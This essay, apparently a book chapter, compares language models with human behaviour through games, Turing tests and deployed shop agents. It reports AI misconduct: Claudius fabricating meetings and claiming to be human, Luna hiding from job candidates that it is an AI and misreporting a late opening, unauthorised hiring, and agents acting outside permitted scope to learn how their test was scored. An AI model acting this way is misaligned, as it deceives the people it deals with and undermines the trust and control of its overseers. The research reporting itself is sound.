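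In reading, then, language models have become less human-like as they have become more capable. In chess, the larger versions of Maia-3 were more human-like, but they were trained on the same behaviour that researchers later tested. Language models learn to predict what people write, which makes them worse at predicting what readers expect. So a network that learns only from human behaviour can still become less like people in some other way.

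These experiments show little about how a model would act. They compare a model's probabilities with reading delays of a fraction of a second. A model whose probabilities differ from a reader's might still be able to identify, if asked, which names would slow a reader down. But the experiments support Griffiths's argument that human limits produce human habits, since the models stopped resembling readers as their memory grew beyond a reader's.

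### A game about money

*Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (Gao, Burtch and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with people in a game that the economists Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein published in 2012. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20, and both receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other receives an extra 20.

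Asking for 20 is safe and needs no thought about the other player. Someone who expects the other player to ask for 20 should ask for 19 and collect 39. Someone who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on. The request therefore roughly indicates how many steps ahead a player is thinking.

No single request is best for everyone, because if all players made the same one, each would gain by asking for a shekel less. (If they all asked for 11, each would do better to ask for 20.) But game theory does give a stable mixture of requests, called a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing. A player who asks for 19 gets 19 for certain and another 20 if the other player asks for 20. This is worth the same as asking for 20 when

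19 + 20 · P(20) = 20,

so P(20), the chance that the other player asks for 20, must be 5%. The same reasoning gives 10% for a request of 19, 15% for 18, 20% for 17 and 25% for 16. The remaining 25% goes to 15. Asking for 14 would bring in only 14 + 20 × 0.25 = 19 shekels on average, so nobody should go that low.

Gao and colleagues gave the instructions to eight language models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and several versions of Llama, between February and April 2024. They ran each model 1,000 times in separate sessions and compared its requests with those of 108 people in the original experiment. They compared the whole distributions because two groups can behave very differently and still have the same average, as when everyone in one group asks for 17 while half of the other asks for 20 and half for 14.

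The typical person asked for 17, which suggests three steps of reasoning. The advanced models mostly asked for 19 or 20, except for GPT-3.5, whose requests varied even more than people's. No model's distribution matched the human one. The differences were not trivial, since some models gave almost the same answer every time, though with 1,000 sessions per model even a trivial difference could be statistically significant.

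Asking one model 1,000 times may be more like asking one person 1,000 times than asking 1,000 people, which could explain why the answers varied so little. The researchers tried to correct for this by recruiting 143 Americans and giving the models each person's age, income, education and other details, but the models' answers did not become more varied or more human-like.

Gao and colleagues also changed the rules. In one version, a player who asks for 20 earns the bonus if the other player asks for 11. People then chose 19 more often and reasoned less deeply overall. GPT-3.5 switched to 12, while GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus didn't change their answers. In another version, which reduced the risk of asking for less, people's choices hardly changed, but GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet changed theirs a great deal. The models therefore differed from people both in their usual choices and in how they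 reacted to rule changes.

Part of the gap was simple misunderstanding. Both Claude models sometimes explained that they would earn the bonus by asking for one shekel *more* than the other player. A better model wouldn't make that mistake, but it still might not act like a person. It could skip the human pattern, which favours 17, and play the equilibrium, where the most common requests are 15 and 16.

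### Examples to copy

Instructions had little useful effect. Asking the models to think step by step or take a deep breath mostly failed to make their answers more human-like. Translating the instructions or telling a model to act as a human player could change its answers considerably, but unpredictably. When given three sample answers, the models clustered around those.

The only method that worked was training GPT-4o further on the choices and reasons of the original players, including those who said they had guessed. After that, the researchers found no significant difference between its requests and the human ones. But GPT-4o had learned from the answers it had to reproduce, so it might not do as well in a new game.

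A model may look human in a famous experiment because it has read about it, which may also explain why models had looked more human in earlier experiments. Language models had reasoned about as deeply as people, or more deeply, in the "beauty contest", a game in which players guess a number that depends on everybody's guesses. This game is much better known than the money request game. When Gao and colleagues asked the models to recite each game's instructions, they succeeded 75% to 100% of the time for the beauty contest but almost never for the money request game.

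All these models are more than two years old, so the exact distributions are out of date. The method remains useful for newer models. Researchers can choose a task that is unlikely to be in the training data, compare all the answers, and check whether the model responds as people do when the rules change.

### Centaur and its critics

In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) further trained a version of Llama 3.1 on data from 160 psychology experiments, in which more than 60,000 participants had made over 10 million choices. The resulting model, also called Centaur, predicted new participants' choices better than psychologists' existing models did. Nature published the work in 2025.

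This kind of training makes a model more human-like on many tasks, but not all. When Gao and colleagues gave Centaur the money request game, its answers varied but still differed from people's.

The number of choices in each test might explain part of the contrast. In most experiments a participant makes many choices, and a model that sees the earlier ones can use them to predict the next. Someone who has pressed the left-hand button nine times in a row will probably press it again, and a model can learn this without knowing why she prefers it. In the money request game each participant chooses only once, so the model has no earlier choices to use.

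*Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is a model of behaviour "sans cognition", not a model of human cognition, because it doesn't propose any mechanism by which people reach their choices. The paper adds that the same approach could probably fit any data with some statistical regularity, whether or not the data came from a human mind. For example, a version of Centaur trained on pigeon behaviour might predict pigeons very well.

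This is a strong objection to treating Centaur as a psychological theory, because accurate prediction isn't explanation. A table of past eclipses may predict the next one accurately without explaining what an eclipse is. The objection is weaker if the question is only whether a machine can behave like a person, since Centaur imitates behaviour. But mechanism matters even then, because a system that gets the right answers by a different process from the one people use may go wrong when the task changes. The money request game may be an example.

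### The Turing test, with and without a character

In the Turing test, people judge for themselves how humanlike a machine is. In Turing's version, a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine, then has to say which is which. Early tests of language models usually let the judge talk to only one of them at a time, which made the test easier for the machine to pass.

In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023), judges took GPT-4 for a person in 49.7% of games when it had its best set of instructions. They took ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, for a person in 22% of games, GPT-3.5 in 20%, and real people in only 66%. A more controlled version, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2025), gave similar figures of 54% for GPT-4, 22% for ELIZA and 67% for people. These results are now dated, and they are hard to interpret because the format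 lets a generous judge call everyone human.

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) used Turing's format, in which a judge decides which of two conversation partners is a person and which is a machine. They recruited 126 students and 158 people from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. In each of the 1,023 games, the judge talked to both partners at once on a split screen for up to five minutes. A machine that no one could tell from a person would win half of its games.

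Some models received background information, such as recent news, and a basic instruction: "Your goal is to convince the interrogator that you are a human." Others were also told to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

| System | Wins against students | Wins against Prolific judges | All wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with the character | 69% | 76% | 73% |
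| Llama 3.1 with the character | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without it | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without it | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without it | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Playing the character doubled GPT-4.5's success rate. Without it, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group, despite being far more capable. Ability alone did not make these models seem human, but with the right instructions, a capable model could use its ability to act like a person, which ELIZA could not.

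Even the basic instruction was to pass as human, so the experiment has no condition that shows what the models do by default. In ordinary use, a chatbot usually says that it is an AI if someone asks. The experiment therefore measures whether the models can pass as human, and the difference in results between the two sets of instructions shows how much help they needed. The persona selection account would attribute this difference to post-training, which had favoured a helpful assistant, and to the longer instructions, which moved the model to another character it could already write.

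If judges could not tell GPT-4.5 from a person, they would have picked it as the human about half the time. They picked it in 73% of games, so they did detect a difference but misread it, and someone who reversed every verdict would have been right 73% of the time. The model fit the judges' idea of a person better than the real people did.

### Longer conversations, Finnish and speech

Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 205 new participants from Prolific and games of 15 minutes instead of five. They used GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. Dolan (2026) reports in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* that GPT-5 won 59% of games and Llama 3.1 won 56% when playing the character, while ELIZA won 17%. In the five-minute games with Prolific judges, Llama had won 65% and ELIZA 27%. Both did worse in the longer games by similar amounts, so the extra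 time may have helped judges a little, but they still couldn't reliably tell Llama from a person.

In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen concluded that the models have "the ability to appear human-like" but may be less able to work out what that takes. Segersven and Henttonen (2026) tested that second ability more directly in a Finnish experiment, *Cultural Competence in Context*. They gave ChatGPT 5.2 the same description of the game that the human players got and asked it to write its own instructions for playing a person. They added only a rule that its answers should be about as long as the human ones.

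They expected the model to fail because it had probably seen much less Finnish than English, and because everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the written language. People can also find it hard to pass as members of the Finnish majority. In earlier research with the same kind of game, even people who had grown up in Finland as the children of Somali immigrants found it difficult.

The model passed. Of 36 judges, 17 identified the person correctly, 16 chose the model and 3 were undecided. The result suggests that a newer model can invent a convincing character for itself, although the researchers had still told it to imitate a person. They did not run the same test on an older model, so the improvement might be due to the different format rather than the newer model.

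The result is also imprecise. The study scored the judges from −1 (all wrong) to 1 (all right), and the average was 0.03. With so few judges, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.36. A score of 0.36 would mean that roughly two judges in three were right. The model passed because the average did not differ significantly from zero, a standard that is easier to meet in a small experiment.

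Speech is still harder to imitate than text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people listened to recorded dialogues and judged whether a machine was taking part. They were right 73% of the time overall, and 84% of the time for ordinary dialogues between a person and a machine. Nine AI models given the same task averaged 45%.

Group discussions may give judges more evidence. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) put 17 people and 19 language models into group discussions in which every participant was both a player and a judge. Participants still sometimes mistook models for people, but the study concludes that people leave recognisable, if ambiguous, traces.

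### What makes a machine seem human

Judges in the American experiments mostly made small talk and asked about feelings and opinions. When they explained their verdicts, they mentioned writing style more often than knowledge or reasoning. Questions about human experience, such as being in love, were among the least effective, perhaps because people have written so much about it. Judges did better when they typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its instructions. Few tried this, though, and those who did may have been better judges anyway.

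In Finland, many judges took slang and missing commas as signs of a person, but the model could produce both. In the rounds where judges relied on language, they were wrong more often than right. They did somewhat better when they looked for personal memories and tastes, or for known weaknesses of language models.

A different group might have identified the model by asking other questions. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers in which a language model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear on a rock face. Whether a machine passes as human therefore depends partly on which people it has to imitate and who is judging.

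Great ability can even reveal that a witness is a machine. In the American experiments, judges who based their verdict on a witness's lack of knowledge were often right, because the witness who didn't know something was usually the person. To be judged human, a model has to withhold much of the information it could give. Turing expected this in 1950, when he suggested that a machine playing his game should make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, since a judge could otherwise recognise it by its accuracy.

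## How AI agents behave in deployment

An agent that runs a shop for weeks faces many choices that nobody planned, whereas in a Turing test or a game about money, a researcher decides in advance which choices a system will face. The agent's conduct is therefore better evidence of its dispositions, but it is also harder to interpret. An agent that acts like a human employee may be pursuing the goal an employee would have, repeating what people write in such situations, or following instructions to act that way.

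### A shop in an office fridge

In early 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The agent, which the staff called Claudius, was told to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack, while people from Andon Labs filled the shelves. It also kept notes, because the shop's full history was too long for the model to work from.

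Claudius was good at finding suppliers and refused requests for dangerous goods, but it lost money. One customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink. The six cans cost $15 online, but Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes, which the staff had started ordering as a joke, at a loss. For a while it told customers to send money to an account that didn't exist. It also gave discounts to people who argued with it. An employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when 99% of the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

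A soft-hearted new shop assistant might also give away too much. However, a person who wanted a profit would have noticed the $85 on offer for a few cans of drink, so Claudius's stated goal explains little of what it did. Anthropic suspects that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests. Poor memory probably contributed, since an agent that relies on notes can agree to a new policy and then lose track of it.

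### Sarah and the blue blazer

Claudius's promise to deliver goods in a blazer was part of a longer episode. On 31 March 2025 it invented a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs. When a real employee said that no Sarah worked there, Claudius sounded annoyed and threatened to find another restocking service. It then claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the fictional home of the Simpsons.

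The next morning, Claudius told customers about the blazer and also mentioned a red tie. When employees replied that a language model can't wear clothes, it tried to send several emails to Anthropic's security staff. Eventually it noticed the date was April Fool's Day. Its notes described a meeting that never happened, in which security told it that someone had, as a joke, modified it to believe it was human. Claudius passed on this explanation and went back to selling snacks.

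People also defend a false memory when someone challenges it, and invent reasons afterwards for behaving oddly. But the address is good evidence that Claudius was drawing on text, because no real shopkeeper has signed a contract there and the model would have encountered it in writing about the programme. This fits the idea that the model was playing a persona and briefly slipped into a human one. The instructions may have contributed, since they called Claudius an "owner" with a home office, although they also described it as a digital agent. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode, but notes that parts of the set-up were deceptive, such as telling Claudius that it was using email when its messages went through Slack.

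### A boss with the same weaknesses

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop did better in a second phase. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, could see what it had paid for each item, and had software to track customers. Weeks in which it lost money became rare. One of the most useful changes was an instruction to check prices and delivery times before making a customer an offer. Anthropic compares this to the procedures that stop human employees from repeating old mistakes.

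The researchers also gave Claudius a chief executive, a second agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and wrote messages such as "Execute with discipline. Build the empire." Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credit doubled. Anthropic thinks the shop may have made money despite Cash's management.

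A human boss is useful partly because he doesn't have exactly the same blind spots as his staff. Cash was Claudius's boss, but both ran on the same underlying model and so had the same habits. Some mornings the researchers found that the two had spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Human colleagues gossip and flatter each other, but they seldom discuss such things for hours. The messages earned nothing and nobody had asked for them, so neither the profit goal nor the instructions explain them. Each agent may simply have amplified the other's enthusiasm. Firmer instructions eventually reduced the problem.

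Both agents were also easy to fool. They nearly signed a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such deals. A human shopkeeper might not know that law either. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a guard for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage, although it had no authority to hire anyone. A human shopkeeper seems less likely to do that. Claudius also accepted an unsupported claim about a staff vote on a name for the chief executive, and announced that an employee called Mihir had won the job.

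Anthropic concludes that the models made business decisions like "a friend who just wants to be nice". That describes the conduct well, although a friend would usually have paid for a gift such as a tungsten cube. Many of the customers were also trying to trick the agents, so these stories probably understate how competent the agents would be with ordinary customers. Journalists were just as hard on the system when the Wall Street Journal installed it in its newsroom. Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles* quotes the newspaper's report that the system gave away a PlayStation and ordered a live fish.

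### The store on Union Street

Andon Labs then had a Claude agent called Luna manage a real shop in San Francisco. It took a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 and a corporate card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna held about 20 job interviews by video call with its camera off, and rejected students of physics and computer science because they had never worked in a shop. The shop, Andon Market, opened on 1 April 2026, and SFist (2026) reported that Luna had failed to schedule any staff for that day.

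Much of what Luna wrote reads like advertising for a small shop. The home page of Andon Market includes the phrase "the most human kind of store" and a statement of belief in "the analog". A post in Luna's voice, *On Running a Real Business*, includes complaints about vendors who "ghost" it. The simplest explanation is that Luna, whose job was to run a boutique, copied this style from the many texts boutique owners have written.

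The shop became famous in August, when Andon Labs announced that Luna had dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. In *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, Stan (2026) explains that Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. It had given the worker only warnings and extra training. Mint's *In a first, AI boss sacks employee at San Francisco retail store*, which relays a report in Time, adds that Luna first recommended a formal warning, and suggested dismissal only after someone at Andon Labs asked it to consider whether the worker was "really the right fit". Lukas Petersson, a co-founder, accepted that the question was leading. Staff at the company reviewed the recommendation and told the worker about the dismissal.

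Luna put off the dismissal at least partly because its handbook had dropped out of its working memory, whereas a human manager may do so because she dreads the conversation. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) describes a later incident that the missing handbook doesn't explain. In July an employee warned Luna of a half-hour delay and then opened the shop 91 minutes late. Luna recorded "no issue", although it didn't need a handbook to detect that the shop had been shut.

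A tendency to agree with whoever is writing to it would explain both Luna's leniency and the dismissal. Luna excused workers when they apologised, and turned against one when its operators hinted that it should. Andon Labs replayed the dismissal with seven leading models. In a post reproduced in Sakshi's *అందుకే.. ఏఐ ఎంత ఎదిగినా.. మనిషి అవసరమే!*, a Telugu news report, it said that most would have made the same decision. If the replay included the operators' leading question, it may have measured how models respond to hints more than how they judge employees.

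One worker told Pirate Wires (2026) that the job was the easiest he had ever had, and called Luna, his AI manager, "a damn near non-entity". He was more worried that Luna wasn't making money. Another worker, Felix Carson, told Time that having an AI boss was "nauseating", though he also found Luna lenient. At least for him, Luna's leniency did not make the job feel like working for a kind person.

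### Where the money went

Luna predicted a profit within three months, which its makers thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Human founders are often too optimistic as well. Time found that the shop's bank balance fell from $100,000 in March to $61,186 five months later, and attributed this partly to lenient management. But five months' rent comes to $37,500. If Luna's account paid the rent, that expense was almost as large as the $38,814 fall, and punctual staff would have made little difference.

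虎嗅网 reports a larger loss, $62,000 in four months, and says the shop fell behind on its rent. Unpaid bills, which a bank balance leaves out, might account for part of the difference. By September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) had relayed a local reporter's account of a shop with no customers. A person could also have failed selling candles and art prints at that rent.

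Moneywise reports that Andon Labs still approves Luna's significant purchases, although Petersson has said that Luna has "full autonomy" apart from signing the lease. The company also monitors whether Luna follows its instructions, and can step in. This makes it hard to tell whether a sensible decision was Luna's own, or whether a bad one would have been worse without supervision.

### When a goal explains more

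Luna was less accommodating when it was hiring. When one applicant remarked on the missing video, it said that it was an AI and had no face. But it chose not to tell other candidates when it judged that doing so would make them less likely to take the job, according to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, a summary of Andon Labs' own account. Human recruiters also keep quiet about a job's drawbacks because they need staff. That shared goal is enough to explain the resemblance, without supposing that Luna felt awkward about being an AI.

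Goals also seem to matter in the more serious incidents of 2026, in which several laboratories' agents acted outside their permitted scope. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, concluded that the agents' main goal in one case seemed to be understanding how their test was scored (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, August 2026). A student might want to know the same thing about an exam, but an agent doesn't need human vanity or fear of failure to find such information useful, as the instrumental convergence thesis predicts. The finding concerns one incident and doesn't establish the motive in the others.

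### Moltbook, a social network for agents

Moltbook, which opened on 27 January 2026, has many agents rather than the one or two that run a shop. It works like the discussion site Reddit, except that AI agents are supposed to write the posts, reply and vote. People quickly noticed agents discussing their own consciousness. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) treats the site as a society with no human users, which would make it a test of whether machines form a human-like community when left alone.

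People steered some of the agents' posts on Moltbook, but the site's data can't give a firm count of them. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) points out that Moltbook doesn't check whether an account is an independent agent, an agent taking directions or a person.

*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) estimates human involvement from the timing of each account's activity. An agent that visits on a schedule posts at regular intervals, while a person's interventions make the intervals uneven. The measure is the coefficient of variation,

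CoV = σ / μ,

where μ is the average gap between posts and σ is the standard deviation of the gaps. Gaps of 28, 30 and 32 minutes give about 0.05, and gaps of 2, 5 and 200 minutes give about 1.3. When a reset forced accounts to log in again, it affected the regular and irregular ones differently, because a scheduled agent had to wait for its owner to notice. This supports the method. The study traces the talk of AI consciousness to accounts with clear signs of human involvement.

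Regular posting times show only that nobody was intervening when the agent posted. Owners write files that set an agent's beliefs, way of talking and subjects, as *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains. An agent that posts about its soul exactly every 30 minutes may be doing so because its owner had already written "you are fascinated by your soul" in such a file. The share of posts "steered by people" could therefore be small or nearly total, depending on whether instructions written in advance count.

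Much of the activity was spam rather than conversation. *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) collected 68,228 posts from the first two weeks and discarded 58% as spam for creating cryptocurrency tokens. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) found an account that published 6,384 posts in 15 days, about one every three and a half minutes, day and night. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) counted 184,909 active agents, far fewer than the 2.45 million accounts the site had registered by early February.

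### A crowd that rarely answers

*The Moltbook Illusion* found that conversation was very shallow among the accounts it classed as autonomous. About 94% of comments replied directly to a post instead of to another comment. When one agent commented on another's post, the second almost never commented in return, and reciprocity was 23 times lower than in human social networks. Agents also seldom sought each other out. In 86% of cases, two agents first came into contact because one found the other's new post in the feed.

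*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) warns that a site can look social when many participants react separately to the same popular posts. These figures fit that description well. Individual posts may resemble Reddit posts because the models were trained on a lot of Reddit text and their owners asked for a personality. But friendships depend on people repeatedly interacting with each other, which these agents mostly didn't do.

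This is weak evidence that language models are not inclined to be sociable. An agent can answer only the replies its harness shows it, and an agent that starts up, reads the newest posts and stops will look unsociable even if its underlying model is inclined to be sociable. Researchers could test whether the harness explains the behaviour by showing some agents every reply they receive and leaving the rest with the ordinary feed.

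The comparison with people is also incomplete. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding that the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of all upvotes, a more unequal distribution than in the human systems used for comparison. The study of frame entrepreneurs had no matching sample from a human forum, which it lists as its most important gap. People who are enthusiastic about AI also repeat each other online, so some habits that look peculiar to agents may come from the topic.

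### No human in the same job

The shop experiments also lacked a human comparison. Anthropic judged Claudius by what it would expect of a human manager, and Petersson said a human boss would probably have dismissed the late worker much sooner. Both may be right, but many human managers tolerate lateness for months. A fair comparison would give several people the same fridge, budget and mischievous customers, and ideally make them rely on written notes to remember earlier conversations.

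The published cases are also only those that someone thought worth publishing. Anthropic makes Claude, and Andon Labs benefits from attention to its experiments. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, says the shop has no clear purpose except marketing, and admits that his article helps with that. The selection probably favours strange stories rather than simply flattering ones, since both companies have described embarrassing failures. Claudius's two days of confusion about a blazer have become better known than the weeks it spent ordering drinks, and Andon Labs called the dismissal "a single event" in a post quoted in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026).

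Luna also lacks a settled character, because the model behind it keeps changing. According to reports, it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in April, Claude Opus 4.8 at the time of the dismissal and Claude Fable 5 during the late opening in July, although Stan's article still listed Sonnet 4.6 in August. A shop worker who learned in the spring how Luna handled lateness was therefore learning about a model that was soon replaced. Petersson told Time that developers are increasingly training models to be "more ruthless", so the next model may be much quicker to dismiss people.
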